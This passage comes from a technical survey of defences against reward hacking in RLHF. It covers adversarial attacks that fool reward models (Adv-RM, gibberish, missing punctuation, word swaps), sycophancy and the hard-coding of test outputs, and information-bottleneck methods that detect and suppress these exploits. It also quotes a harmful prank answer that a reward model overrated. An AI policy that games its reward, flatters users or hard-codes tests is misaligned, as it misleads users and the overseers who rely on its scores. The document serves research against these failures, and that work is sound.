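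Maximising the difference between the two scores would be simpler, but it would also reward excellent answers to which both models give high but different scores. The table shows this with invented scores, for $\lambda = 10$ and a threshold of 0.

| Answer | Target | Second model | Difference | Adversarial reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bad, overrated by the target only | 0.5 | −2.0 | 2.5 | 20.5 |
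| Excellent, scored higher by the target | 4.0 | 1.0 | 3.0 | −6.0 |
| Ordinary | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | −4.5 |
| Ordinary, plus flattery that both models reward | 1.5 | 1.5 | 0 | −13.5 |
| Bad, and scored low by both | −2.0 | −2.0 | 0 | −27.0 |

The difference is largest for the excellent answer, while the adversarial reward is largest for the bad answer that only the target overrates.

The full procedure has five steps:

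1. Train the adversarial policy, starting from an ordinary language model, and collect the answers it writes along the way.
2. Keep an answer if the target scores it above the threshold and if $r_1 - \lambda r_2$ is more than 1.96 standard deviations above its average for ordinary answers.
3. Pair each of these with an ordinary answer to the same prompt that the target scores above average, and label the ordinary answer as chosen.
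4. Add about 1,000 such pairs to the original preference data and train a new reward model from scratch.
5. Attack the new model in the same way. After two rounds, the attack no longer succeeded.

The target ranks every one of these pairs the wrong way round, so each has a strong effect on training.

### When disagreement indicates a bad answer

The labels in step 3 are right only if a large disagreement between the models means the answer is bad. Bukharin and colleagues tested this using a 70-billion-parameter reward model as a stand-in for true quality. Researchers call the score from such a stand-in the gold reward. They relabeled a preference dataset with the large model, then trained two smaller reward models, identical except for their random seed, on the new labels.

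Disagreement between the two models had almost no correlation with the gold reward on ordinary answers (−0.05), but a strong negative correlation on answers from the adversarial policy (−0.70). Bukharin and colleagues conclude that disagreement is informative only when it is large. That would make it a poor penalty during policy training, which is how cautious ensembles use it, but a useful way to find bad answers. Part of the contrast may be statistical, since a correlation is usually weaker when one quantity hardly varies.

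They used the same setting to test each part of the method. They counted an attack as successful if the target scored the answer above average but the answer's gold reward was more than 1.96 standard deviations below average. The success rate was 93% with the full method, 73% without the filter in step 2, 16% with equal weights for the two models, and zero without the threshold. In the last case, the policy could presumably earn its reward by writing answers that both models scored low.

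### Failures in three large reward models

Bukharin and colleagues then attacked three reward models that ranked near the top of RewardBench. Four people compared the adversarial answers with ordinary ones, using 50 pairs per method, without knowing which method had produced an answer. The table gives the share of pairs in which the judge preferred the answer that the reward model had scored lower.

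| Reward model | Human judges | DeepSeek-R1 | Llama 405B | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B | 100% | 99% | 99% | High scores for repeating the prompt |
| Llama-3.1-Nemotron-70B-Reward | 83% | 71% | 24% | High scores for long text with gibberish in the middle |
| Nemotron-4-340B-Reward | 79% | 76% | 82% | High scores for text without punctuation |

For comparison, they trained a policy on each reward model in the ordinary way, for three times the number of steps that gave the best results. These policies' answers fooled the reward models in only 18% to 24% of the human comparisons. Zhang, Huo and colleagues (2026) found in *Fooling Reward Models with Gibberish* that reward models can even score meaningless text above good reference answers.

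Human evaluators judged about a fifth of the adversarial answers for the two Nemotron models to be no worse than the ordinary ones, so adding the adversarial answers as rejected answers would introduce some wrong labels. A language model may not check them any better. Llama 405B confirmed only 24% of the failures in the 70-billion-parameter model, and Bukharin and colleagues suspect that adversarial answers can fool such judges too.

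The failures hardly transferred from one reward model to another. Attacks on the other models had a weak effect on the Skywork model, and there was no transfer between the Nemotron models. A developer would therefore have to run the attack separately for each reward model. But the lack of transfer is partly due to the design of the search. The attacks on the other two models used the 70-billion-parameter model as the second model, so the adversarial policy lost reward for any answer that the 70-billion-parameter model also scored highly.

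### The effect on policy training

Bukharin and colleagues attacked the large models as a demonstration but did not repair them. They tested the full procedure on reward models with 8 billion parameters, which they then used to train Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. According to the judges, the policy kept improving for two to three times as many steps as with an ordinary reward model. In the experiment with a gold reward, the best policy from each run with Adv-RM was only slightly better than the best without it. Like PAR, Adv-RM mainly delays the point at which training starts to make the policy worse.

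Training was also more stable with Adv-RM than with two ensembles, one that averaged its members' scores and one that subtracted their standard deviation. RRM, which borrows answers from other prompts, came closer to Adv-RM. Bukharin and colleagues call RRM quite a strong baseline and note that a developer could combine the two methods.

RRM needs far more data, though. In these experiments it expanded the preference data to two to five times its original size, while Adv-RM added about 1,000 pairs per round. The reason may be that answers borrowed from other prompts don't fool the reward model, which they never did in 128 attempts in the attack experiments.

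On RewardBench, accuracy rose only from 83.29% to 83.99%. Accuracy increased from 61.2% to 64.0% on difficult chat pairs and from 89.4% to 90.7% on reasoning, but fell by about a point on easy chat pairs. Bukharin and colleagues also used this benchmark to select checkpoints, so it is not an independent test. A small gain is unsurprising because the benchmark contains few answers like those the adversarial policy writes.

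Two rounds of adversarial training triple the total training time, from 224 to 672 hours on Nvidia A100 processors. Ordinary training takes 32 hours for the reward model and 192 for the policy. Each adversarial round adds 192 hours for the attacking policy and 32 for a new reward model.

### Limits of a single attack

Policies performed best when the reward model had trained on about 1,000 adversarial pairs, and worse when it had trained on more. Bukharin and colleagues suspect that the adversarial answers are too similar, so the reward model overfits to them. Once an adversarial policy can fool the reward model by leaving out punctuation, training does little to make it find other flaws, and a thousand more examples of missing punctuation don't teach the reward model about those flaws.

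The attack's failure after two rounds is also limited evidence of robustness, because a different or more thorough attack might still succeed. Tamber, Oyarhoseini and Lin (2026), in *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models*, trained a document-retrieval model, which also scores text, to resist small edits such as swapped characters. Training reduced the success rate of a limited search for damaging edits from 72% to 9%. When they searched more widely and for four times as many steps, training reduced the success rate only from 99.7% to 78%.

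### Whether disagreement can expose length or flattery

A bias that comes from the preference labels tends to appear in every reward model trained on them. To see what this means for Adv-RM, write each score as the sum of true quality $q$, an error $c$ that both models share, and an error of its own:

$$r_1 = q + c + u_1, \qquad r_2 = q + c + u_2$$

The difference $r_1 - r_2$ is $u_1 - u_2$, so the shared error cancels out. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) makes this argument for any number of judges. Disagreement between judges measures only the part of their errors that they do not share, so they can agree almost perfectly and still share an error. The shared part cannot be determined from their scores without outside evidence or further assumptions.

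The objective used by Adv-RM makes matters worse for such errors:

$$r_1 - \lambda r_2 = (1-\lambda)(q + c) + u_1 - \lambda u_2$$

With $\lambda = 10$, a one-point bonus that both models give for flattery lowers the adversarial reward by nine points, as in the fourth row of the invented table, which leads the search away from flattery. Flattery raises the adversarial reward only when the target model's bonus is more than ten times the second model's.

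Adv-RM should work better when the second model has the opposite bias. If $r_2$ is one of the newer models that Fein and colleagues tested, the search should readily find padded answers that the older DeBERTa overrates. No pair of their five models would reliably expose the penalty on hedging, because all five share it. Adv-RM is also unsuited to finding this penalty because it searches for bad answers with high scores, not good answers with low ones.

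The added pairs could even strengthen a shared bias. Adv-RM selects ordinary answers that the target reward model scores above average and labels them as chosen. If the target favours length, the chosen answers will tend to be longer.

*Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking* (Beigi, Jin and colleagues, 2026) reports better results than we would expect from this reasoning. It compares several methods on three known forms of reward hacking. Sycophancy here means abandoning a correct answer when the user disagrees, and gaming means passing visible programming tests by tricks such as hard-coding the expected output. The table shows results for Llama-3.1-8B.

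| Training | Sycophancy | Average tokens | Gaming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before policy training | 34.1% | 142 | 3.8% |
| PPO, ordinary reward model | 67.6% | 341 | 56.9% |
| PPO, average of an ensemble | 49.8% | 219 | 40.6% |
| PPO, Adv-RM | 47.6% | 198 | 36.4% |
| PPO, reward model retrained on the Hacker's answers | 43.1% | 184 | 32.3% |
| PPO, Adversarial Reward Auditing | 36.4% | 157 | 18.4% |

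Ordinary training raised sycophancy by 33.5 points, and Adv-RM removed 20 of those points along with most of the growth in response length. But averaging an ensemble did nearly as well, and a stronger KL penalty alone brought sycophancy down to 53.8%. Both of these methods make the policy exploit the reward less in general, without identifying flattery, and Adv-RM may have worked partly in the same way. The drop in the policy's helpfulness score from 79.2 to 72.8 with Adv-RM fits this explanation.

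Beigi and colleagues attribute the remaining sycophancy and gaming to biases that both reward models learned from the same data. This explanation is plausible, but they did not test it by changing the second model, and they ran Adv-RM as a competitor to their own method.

That method, Adversarial Reward Auditing, needs no second reward model. A policy called the Hacker searches for high-scoring exploits while a classifier, the Auditor, learns to recognise them from the reward model's activations. During later policy training, the classifier reduces the reward for answers that look like exploits. The variant in the fifth row of the table uses only the Hacker's answers, as additional training data for the reward model, and still improves on Adv-RM in all three tests. A search that does not depend on disagreement therefore seems to find more of these biases. However, Beigi and colleagues helped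 the method by checking the Auditor's examples of good answers against a measure of the particular problem, such as sycophancy, which makes the result less relevant to biases that nobody has named.

### Combining several kinds of attack

A developer can avoid the question of which answers are bad by starting from an existing answer and making edits that should not improve it. Tamber and colleagues do this for reward models. For an answer $y$ and an edited version $\tilde y$, they add a penalty to the usual training loss:

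$$w \cdot \max\big(0,\; r(x,\tilde y) - r(x,y)\big)^2$$

The penalty is zero unless the edit raises the score. If it raises the score by 0.5, the penalty is $0.25w$, and if it raises the score by 2, the penalty is $4w$. The weight $w$ sets the strength of the training.

Three forms of training edit the text. Simple edits insert, delete or swap characters and words. Gradient-guided edits replace tokens with others that should raise the score, based on the network's gradients. Injections insert an unrelated sentence. A fourth form, PGD, does not change the text but shifts the numerical representation of its tokens in the direction that most increases the loss. Combined training uses all four.

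To test transfer, Tamber and colleagues trained 3-billion-parameter reward models on each form separately and then attacked them in several ways. The first three attacks in the table succeed if a rejected answer outscores the chosen one after at most 512 rounds of edits. The last succeeds if an unrelated sentence raises the chosen answer's score. None of the models were trained on the attack with plausible word swaps, in which a language model proposes words that fit the context.

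| Training | Simple edits | Gradient-guided edits | Plausible word swaps | Unrelated sentence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 93.3% | 95.3% | 99.3% | 2.33% |
| Simple edits | 67.0% | 88.0% | 96.0% | 1.79% |
| Gradient-guided edits | 73.7% | 68.3% | 97.0% | 2.04% |
| PGD | 89.0% | 92.7% | 98.0% | 1.99% |
| Injections | 85.0% | 92.0% | 97.7% | 0.03% |
| Combined | 62.7% | 64.7% | 97.0% | 0.03% |

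Training on either simple or gradient-guided edits gave some protection against the other, but little against injected sentences. Combined training protected against each attack at least as well as training specialised for that attack. It barely reduced accuracy, which averaged 62.9% on two benchmarks compared with 63.3% for ordinary training.

No form of training stopped the plausible word swaps, although combined training raised the average number of edits needed from 49 to 83. These results are the most worrying because the altered text is more readable than that of the other attacks, and so closer to what a policy might write. Some of the altered answers may deserve their higher scores, though, because enough swaps can change a rejected answer's meaning.

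Tamber and colleagues also applied combined training to an 8-billion-parameter reward model and trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct against it. They compared the resulting policy with one trained against the ordinary reward model. At a KL coefficient of 0.02, an AI judge preferred the policy from combined training in 46.1% of comparisons and the ordinary one in 39.9%. At 0.01, the figures were 46.3% and 42.6%. The policy from combined training also stayed closer to the reference model, which suggests that it found fewer exploits.

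Robustness probably contributed to the wins. Combined training raised this reward model's benchmark average from 66.9% to 67.8%, so better accuracy may also have helped, but a version with stronger adversarial training averaged only 67.1% and produced policies that were about as good. The comparison measured overall preference and did not measure the effects of length, formatting or flattery separately.

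The edits have little to do with those biases. Adding an unrelated sentence is a kind of padding, but the ordinary reward model scored the answer higher with that sentence only 2.33% of the time. Relevant padding, such as restating the answer, is more likely to raise the score, but none of the edits produces it.

### Searching in both directions

Adv-RM finds only bad answers with high scores. REFORM, the method in *Teach a Reward Model to Correct Itself* (Pathmanathan and Huang, 2025), also searches for good answers with low scores. It uses the reward model's own scores to guide a language model toward answers that the reward model misjudges.

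To find a good answer with a low score, the method starts from a policy trained to write preferred answers. At each step, it takes the policy's five most likely next tokens and picks the one that gives the partial answer the lowest score, with an adjustment to keep the text fluent. The result should still be a good answer because a good policy considers each of its tokens likely. To find bad answers with high scores, the method trains a policy on the preference data with all labels reversed and picks the tokens that raise the score most.

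REFORM does this only for the 5% of training pairs with the lowest loss, which earlier work had found to be especially influential. It keeps a new answer if the reward model misranks it against the other answer in the original pair, adds the corrected pair to the data, and retrains the reward model from scratch. Retraining on all the data is important because when Pathmanathan and Huang fine-tuned the existing model on the new pairs alone, its accuracy on one dataset fell from 68.75% to 51.51%, barely better than guessing.

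One mistake it found involved a request for something to put in a person's shampoo as a prank. An answer recommending dirt, cat litter and crushed vitamin capsules scored 0.73, while a clumsy, apologetic refusal scored −3.56.

REFORM was tested on two datasets about helpful and harmless answers. REFORM increased the data by about a tenth, from 42,537 pairs to 46,790 on the first dataset, where RRM used 340,296. Accuracy on unaltered pairs fell from 63.28% to 62.69% on the first dataset and from 68.75% to 67.01% on the second, a loss of about three and nine pairs out of 512. An AI judge rated policies trained on the corrected reward models slightly less harmful, and the effects on diversity were mixed.

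Pathmanathan and Huang also padded the preferred answers, misspelled or capitalised harmful words in them, or repeated harmful phrases, and measured how many more pairs the reward model then got wrong. On average, REFORM lost less accuracy than RRM or ordinary training, though it did slightly worse on capitalisation. The padding test cannot detect a preference for length, because it lengthens only the preferred answer, which a reward model that favours long answers would easily rank first.

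In principle, REFORM could find the penalty on hedging that Fein and colleagues measured, because a hedged correct answer is a good answer with a low score. Nobody has reported testing this. The method also depends on the original labels to tell good answers from bad. If annotators favoured flattery, the policy trained on their choices will flatter and the policy trained on reversed labels will not. The new pairs would then teach the reward model to prefer flattery even more.

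## Limiting the information a reward model can use

An ordinary reward model computes its score from thousands of activations, which encode nearly everything about an answer, including its length, layout and tone. Variational methods limit how much of this information can affect the score. A reward model that can keep only a little information about each answer should keep whatever best predicts people's choices and lose details that merely accompanied good answers, without the developer having to name those details. Whether a bias disappears depends on how well the biased feature predicts people's choices, which can be measured using information theory.

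### How much a cue reveals

The entropy of a label $Y$ measures how uncertain it is:

$$H(Y) = -\sum_y p(y)\log p(y)$$

Entropy is measured in nats when the logarithm is natural. If both answers in a pair are equally likely to be chosen, the entropy is $\ln 2$, or 0.693 nats. This is also the loss of a reward model that gives both answers the same score.

Mutual information is the amount by which knowing $X$ reduces the uncertainty about $Y$:

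$$I(X;Y) = H(Y) - H(Y\mid X) = \mathbb{E}\left[\log\frac{p(x,y)}{p(x)\,p(y)}\right]$$

Unlike a Pearson correlation, it is zero only if $X$ and $Y$ are independent.

Suppose the longer answer wins in 80% of pairs. Without any information about the answers, the uncertainty about which one wins is $\ln 2 = 0.693$ nats. Given which answer is longer, it falls to $-0.8\ln 0.8 - 0.2\ln 0.2 = 0.500$ nats. Length therefore provides 0.193 nats of information per pair, and a reward model that used only length could lower its average loss from 0.693 to 0.500.

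The information bottleneck, which Naftali Tishby and colleagues proposed in 2000, compresses an input $X$ into a code $Z$ that still predicts a target $Y$. It maximises $I(Z;Y) - \beta I(X;Z)$, so each nat that the code keeps about the input lowers the objective by $\beta$.

### Deriving the InfoRM loss

Miao, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *InfoRM*, brought this idea to reward models. With $X$ as the answers, $Z$ as their code and $Y$ as the preference label, they want to maximise

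$$I(Z;Y) - \beta\, I(X;Z\mid Y)$$

The second term is the information that the code contains about the answers beyond what the label provides. The coefficient $\beta$ sets the strength of the compression and is unrelated to the KL coefficient in policy training.

Neither term is practical to compute for text. Training therefore maximises a quantity that is easier to compute and, apart from a constant, never exceeds the original objective. Three steps lead to it:

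1. The code depends only on the answers, so $I(X;Z\mid Y) = I(X;Z) - I(Z;Y)$. This is at most $I(X;Z)$, and using $I(X;Z)$ instead can only overstate the penalty.
2. $I(X;Z)$ is the average KL divergence between the code distribution of a particular input, $p(z\mid x)$, and the distribution of codes overall, $p(z)$. Replacing the unknown $p(z)$ with a fixed distribution $p_0(z)$ adds $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p(z)\,\|\,p_0(z))$. This is never negative, so the penalty is again overstated if anything.
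3. $I(Z;Y) = H(Y) + \mathbb{E}[\log p(y\mid z)]$. A network's estimate $q(y\mid z)$ cannot achieve a higher average log-likelihood than the true $p(y\mid z)$, so using $q$ can only understate this term. $H(Y)$ is a constant that training can ignore.

Every approximation errs in the same direction, so the result is a lower bound. It is called variational because training varies $q$ and the codes to raise the bound. With the Bradley–Terry model as $q$, the objective becomes

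$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\log\sigma\big(g(z^+) - g(z^-)\big) - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p(z\mid x,y^+)\,\|\,p_0\big) - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p(z\mid x,y^-)\,\|\,p_0\big)\Big]$$

where $x$ is now the prompt, and $z^+$ and $z^-$ are the codes of the chosen and rejected answers. The language model outputs a mean $\mu$ and a standard deviation $s$ for each number in the code, then adds random noise of that size. A small network $g$ turns the noisy code into a score. The fixed distribution $p_0$ is a standard normal, so each number costs

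$$\tfrac{1}{2}\big(\mu^2 + s^2 - 1 - \ln s^2\big)$$

A number with $\mu = 0$ and $s = 1$ has no penalty, but it is noise that carries no information about the answer. With $\mu = 2$ and $s = 0.5$, the penalty is 2.32 nats, which adds 0.23 to the loss at $\beta = 0.1$. Training will keep that number only if it lowers the preference loss by more than 0.23.

### Strong biases and weak signs of quality

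Since the length cue reduces the loss by 0.193 nats per pair, the bottleneck drops it only if encoding it takes more than $0.193/\beta$ nats. At $\beta = 0.1$, the value that worked best for Miao and colleagues, this limit is 1.93 nats. An ideal code can record which answer is longer in 0.693 nats, so the bottleneck keeps the cue.

A noisy record of a cue carries less information than an exact one, so it incurs a smaller penalty. For a single yes-or-no cue that predicts the label with accuracy $a$, keeping at least a noisy record improves prediction enough to outweigh the penalty whenever $(2a-1)^2 > \beta$. At $\beta = 0.1$, the cue must be more than about 66% accurate.

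| Accuracy of the cue | Worth per pair | Highest acceptable cost at $\beta = 0.1$ | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 55% | 0.005 nats | 0.05 nats | Dropped |
| 60% | 0.020 nats | 0.20 nats | Dropped |
| 70% | 0.082 nats | 0.82 nats | Kept |
| 80% | 0.193 nats | 1.93 nats | Kept |
| 90% | 0.368 nats | 3.68 nats | Kept |

Compression thus removes weak cues before strong ones, whether or not they are biases. If flattery predicts the label 80% of the time and a subtle legal error predicts it 60% of the time, the reward model will keep the flattery cue and stop detecting the error. Increasing $\beta$ doesn't help, because compression would still remove the error cue first.

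The calculation treats each cue in isolation, but whether the objective keeps a cue depends on how much it adds to the others. If annotators respond only to quality and the code already captures quality, length adds nothing and even a small $\beta$ will remove it. If annotators also reward length for its own sake, length adds information about the labels, so the objective counts it as relevant.

In the three datasets that Singhal and colleagues studied, the longer answer was preferred 56% to 63% of the time. A bottleneck with $\beta = 0.1$ should therefore drop information that only identifies which answer is longer. But a reward model can also use the size of the difference in length, and a large difference may predict the label better.

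### What InfoRM achieved

Miao and colleagues first tested InfoRM using a 7-billion-parameter reward model as the source of the gold reward. They trained smaller reward models, with up to 1.4 billion parameters, on its preferences, and in one version of the data they reversed 25% of the labels. When they trained a policy against an ordinary reward model, that model's score kept rising but the gold reward eventually fell. With InfoRM, both kept rising. A KL penalty also stabilised training with the ordinary reward model, but coefficients above 0.001 clearly lowered the final gold reward.

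They then trained Vicuna-7B on human preferences and had GPT-4 compare the resulting policies. The comparison below is with an ordinary reward model and the best KL penalty they found.

| Test prompts | InfoRM wins | Ties | InfoRM loses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 49.0% | 31.5% | 19.5% |
| Harmlessness | 44.3% | 44.2% | 11.4% |
| AlpacaFarm (general instructions) | 38.5% | 35.2% | 26.3% |
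| Summarisation | 68.6% | 21.5% | 9.8% |

InfoRM's advantage over WARM, which averages the weights of several reward models, was less consistent. On AlpacaFarm, InfoRM won 30.3% of comparisons against WARM and lost 29.2%.

Policies trained with InfoRM also wrote much shorter answers, which fits the prediction that a weak length cue disappears. Miao and colleagues report that InfoRM reduced needless refusals too, but their evidence is mainly examples. InfoRM was about as accurate as the ordinary reward model on the human preference data (73.7% against 73.6% for helpfulness) and more accurate on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions (46.9% against 40.6%).

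InfoRM may have lost some subtle signs of quality without a visible drop in these accuracies, because a cue worth 0.02 nats hardly changes the average. It is also unclear whether stronger compression would have worked better, since 0.1 was the largest value in the stated search range for $\beta$.

Miao and colleagues also give an upper bound on the generalisation error, the difference between the loss on the training sample and the expected loss on the distribution it came from. The bound depends on how much information the code keeps. A bias in that distribution affects both losses, so a small generalisation error doesn't mean that the reward model is unbiased.

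### Detecting reward hacking in the code

The compressed code can also help detect reward hacking. After policy training, Miao and colleagues asked GPT-4 to identify hacked answers by looking for excessive caution, failure to address the request, and repetitive or meaningless text. Most of these answers had codes far from those of the starting model's answers. Outliers in an ordinary reward model's activations were a much less reliable sign of hacking.

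The 2024 paper measured this with a clustering score. Miao, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, replaced it with the Mahalanobis distance:

$$D(z) = \sqrt{(z-m)^\top \Sigma^{-1}(z-m)}$$

Here $m$ and $\Sigma$ are the mean and covariance of the codes for the starting model's answers. The distance gives more weight to deviations in directions where these codes vary little.

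For example, suppose a code consists of two uncorrelated numbers with mean 0 and standard deviations 2 and 0.5. An answer at $(4, 0)$ has a squared distance of 4, while one at $(2, 2)$ has a squared distance of 17, although it is closer to the centre in ordinary distance. If the starting codes follow a normal distribution, the probability of a squared distance at least this large is 13.5% for the first answer and 0.02% for the second. The method flags answers for which this probability is below 1%, and the share of flagged answers indicates how severe the hacking is. A developer can monitor that share and stop training when it jumps.

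### Penalising outliers during policy training

The same distance can serve as a penalty in policy training. With a weight $\gamma$, Miao and colleagues maximise

$$\mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y) - \gamma D(z)\big]$$

This penalty is called IBL. Unlike a KL penalty, it lets the policy change its wording freely as long as the codes stay close to those of the starting model.

They tested it on four language models, again with GPT-4 as the judge. Each entry in the table gives wins and losses against a policy trained with an ordinary reward model and a KL penalty.

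| Language model | Helpfulness: InfoRM | Helpfulness: with IBL | Harmlessness: InfoRM | Harmlessness: with IBL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama2-7B | 64.4–9.9 | 66.3–9.6 | 34.9–28.4 | 42.8–16.1 |
| Llama3-8B | 63.1–12.1 | 71.2–6.9 | 25.1–27.3 | 42.1–18.8 |
| Mistral-7B | 70.5–9.1 | 76.1–8.8 | 37.6–32.9 | 45.2–20.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 62.1–14.7 | 64.8–11.3 | 29.7–37.8 | 33.9–27.1 |

InfoRM alone did well on helpfulness prompts, but on harmlessness prompts it narrowly lost with Llama3-8B and clearly lost with Qwen2.5-7B. Miao and colleagues found that some reward hacking remained on the harmlessness prompts. This may be because caution strongly predicts which answer annotators prefer when a prompt is harmful, so the bottleneck keeps that cue and the policy can exaggerate it. They did not test this explanation, but we would expect this pattern from the calculation above.

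Adding IBL turned both losses into wins. It helped less when the training prompts were less likely to cause reward hacking. With two helpfulness prompts for every harmlessness prompt, the policy with IBL beat the one without it by only 28.5% to 19.8% on harmlessness and 26.3% to 24.0% on helpfulness.

IBL also kept the share of flagged answers low, but this is weak evidence because IBL penalises the same distance that is used to flag answers. The win rates are better evidence. The distance also only measures how unusual an answer's code is, so it cannot distinguish an unusually good answer from a hacked one, and it will miss a bias that already affects ordinary answers, such as a penalty for hedging.

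The 2025 results also include a limited test of style bias. On RM-Bench, which pairs correct and incorrect answers in different styles, InfoRM's overall accuracy was only 0.4 to 1.2 points higher than the ordinary reward model's. Accuracy on the Hard pairs, where the incorrect answer has the more elaborate style, would have been more informative.

### DIR: limiting information about a named attribute

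Li and colleagues object that general compression cannot guarantee the removal of a bias, because it places no constraint on the biased attribute itself. Their method, DIR, uses a label $b$ for the attribute, such as whether the chosen answer is the longer one. It aims to maximise

$$I(\hat c\,;\,x,y_1,y_2) - \lambda\, I(\hat c\,;\,b)$$

where $\hat c$ is the reward model's predicted preference. The first term asks the prediction to depend on the prompt and the two answers, and the second penalises any information it gives about the attribute.

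For the first term, DIR uses a lower bound whose only trainable part is the average log-likelihood of the labels. Maximising it amounts to ordinary Bradley–Terry training. The second term needs an upper bound, because the aim is to make it small. The prediction cannot contain more information about $b$ than the activations $h$ from which the reward model computes it, so DIR limits the information in the activations. A small classifier $q(b\mid h)$ learns to predict the attribute from the difference between the two answers' activations. The bound, called CLUB, compares how well the classifier predicts the true attributes and randomly reassigned ones:

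$$I(h;b) \;\le\; \mathbb{E}_{p(h,b)}[\log q(b\mid h)] - \mathbb{E}_{p(h)p(b)}[\log q(b\mid h)]$$

If the classifier can only guess, both terms are equal and the penalty is zero. Suppose it always gives one option a probability of 90% and is right 90% of the time. Its average log-likelihood is −0.325 for the true attributes and, if the two options are equally common, −1.204 for the reassigned ones. The bound is then 0.88 nats, while the true mutual information is 0.37 nats, so the penalty can be much larger than the amount of information leaked. The bound is reliable only if the classifier is accurate, so training alternates between updating the classifier and the reward model.

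Adversarial debiasing treats the same task as a minimax game in which one network is trained to recover the bias and another to hide it. DIR's alternating updates work similarly. With either approach, a classifier's failure to detect the bias information does not prove it is gone, since a stronger classifier might find it.

### Length and formatting

For the length test, Li and colleagues trained reward models based on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. On RM-Bench, the correlation between length and score was 0.533 with ordinary training and 0.468 with DIR, the lowest of any method they compared. Most of the correlation remained, although some of it may reflect differences between prompts. In the training data, the chosen answers were shorter on average than the rejected ones.

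When policies were trained with PPO, the DIR policy's answers on the Arena-Hard benchmark averaged 679 tokens, compared with 722 for ALBM, which adjusts the value of length to the prompt, and 754 for the original model. An AI judge preferred the DIR policy's answers to the original model's 54.3% of the time.

Across nine tests of knowledge and reasoning, DIR raised the average score from 62.8% to 66.2%, while InfoRM left it unchanged. Most of DIR's gain came from TriviaQA, where accuracy rose from 32.6% to 55.9%. Its average gain on the other eight tests was 0.9 points. An ordinary open reward model also raised TriviaQA accuracy, to 49.0%, so only part of DIR's improvement there can be due to removing length bias.

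The results on formatting are much clearer. Li and colleagues repeated Zhang and colleagues' experiment, in which adding a small number of pairs teaches a reward model to prefer bold type and lists. They compared DIR with format decoupling, the earlier paper's correction.

| Preference for the formatted version | Ordinary training | Format decoupling | DIR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bold type | 89.0% | 50.5% | 51.2% |
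| Lists | 92.5% | 53.0% | 52.0% |

Both corrections brought the preference close to the ideal 50%. DIR was also 6.5 to 8.7 points more accurate than ordinary training on three parts of RewardBench, but 5.3 points less accurate on the fourth.

### DIR and InfoRM on a flattering phrase

Li and colleagues also compared DIR with InfoRM. They added "Yes, you are right." to the start of one answer in 20%, 40% or 80% of the training pairs, and the answer with the phrase was the chosen one in 30%, 50% or 70% of those pairs. They measured accuracy on unaltered test pairs and on a version with the phrase added to the rejected answers. The table shows both accuracies for the 70% settings.

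| Training pairs with the phrase | Ordinary training | InfoRM | DIR |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 85.2 → 83.1 | 86.0 → 86.6 | 87.5 → 85.1 |
| 40% | 84.4 → 82.6 | 86.3 → 87.2 | 87.4 → 88.6 |
| 80% | 86.4 → 79.7 | 86.4 → 84.0 | 87.2 → 86.2 |

In the last row, the phrase reduced the ordinary reward model's result by 6.7 points, InfoRM's by 2.4 and DIR's by 1.0. A strong cue seems to have partly survived InfoRM's compression. But InfoRM also lost 2.4 points in one setting where the phrase was equally common in chosen and rejected answers, so a drop of that size may be noise.

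DIR had the highest accuracy on the altered pairs in eight of the nine settings, but a reward model that penalises the phrase would also do well there, because the phrase appears only in rejected answers. A model that ignored the phrase would be equally accurate on both versions of the pairs. Averaged over the nine settings, the absolute difference between the two accuracies was 3.5 points for ordinary training, 3.0 for DIR and 1.7 for InfoRM. By that measure, InfoRM came closer than DIR to ignoring the phrase, even though DIR had a label for it.

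The test also covers only a narrow kind of sycophancy. The experimenters inserted the phrase whether or not the user was right, so the test measures sensitivity to a stock opening. A reward model could pass and still prefer answers that adopt a user's mistake without using that phrase.

### Recovering the variables behind an answer

Ng and colleagues ask when it is possible to prove that a representation contains everything about an answer except the bias. They assume that a set of hidden variables generates each prompt and answer:

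$$t = g(z_{\mathrm{free}}, z_{\mathrm{bias}})$$

Here $t$ is the text and $g$ is invertible, so the text determines the hidden variables. The developer also observes a label $b$ for the suspected bias, such as length. The variables in $z_{\mathrm{bias}}$ depend on $b$, and $z_{\mathrm{free}}$ is the largest set of hidden variables that is independent of $b$.

Their first theorem is that $z_{\mathrm{free}}$ can be recovered if the data vary enough with $b$, meaning that any set of hidden values whose definition involves $z_{\mathrm{bias}}$ must have different probabilities under at least two values of $b$. The recovery is up to an invertible transformation, which is enough for a reward model because such a transformation loses no information.

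For example, suppose accuracy is independent of length and padding increases with length. A learned variable equal to accuracy plus half the padding would have a higher average among long answers, so we could detect the padding from its distribution. A variable equal to twice the accuracy would have the same distribution at every length, and a reward model could use it just as well as accuracy itself. In the general proof, the recovered variables must have the same distribution for every value of $b$, and under the condition above, any dependence on $z_{\mathrm{bias}}$ would make those distributions differ.

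The guarantee is a drawback when the feature is partly informative. If longer answers contain more useful detail, the amount of detail depends on length and belongs to $z_{\mathrm{bias}}$, so a reward model that uses only $z_{\mathrm{free}}$ cannot reward that detail.

### Recovery without a label for the bias

A second theorem relies on a variety of annotators instead of the label. Each annotator's reward is a weighted sum of some of the hidden variables, plus noise. If one annotator responds to variables 1 to 4 and another to variables 3 to 5, they share variables 3 and 4. Ng and colleagues prove that the shared variables can be recovered, again up to an invertible transformation, if the hidden variables and the annotators' weights both vary enough.

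For the shared variables to be the right ones, every annotator must also respond to every variable that matters, and no irrelevant variable may influence all annotators. If every annotator likes confident wording, for example, the method cannot distinguish confidence from quality.

### How the method works in practice

The experiments of Ng and colleagues use a label for the bias. Their implementation, CARD, first trains a variational autoencoder, a network that compresses a text into a noisy code and then reconstructs the text from it. The loss is

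$$-\mathbb{E}[\log p(t\mid z)] + \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(q(z\mid t)\,\|\,p(z\mid b)\big) + \lambda\,\mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{HSIC}(z_{\mathrm{free}}, b)\big]$$

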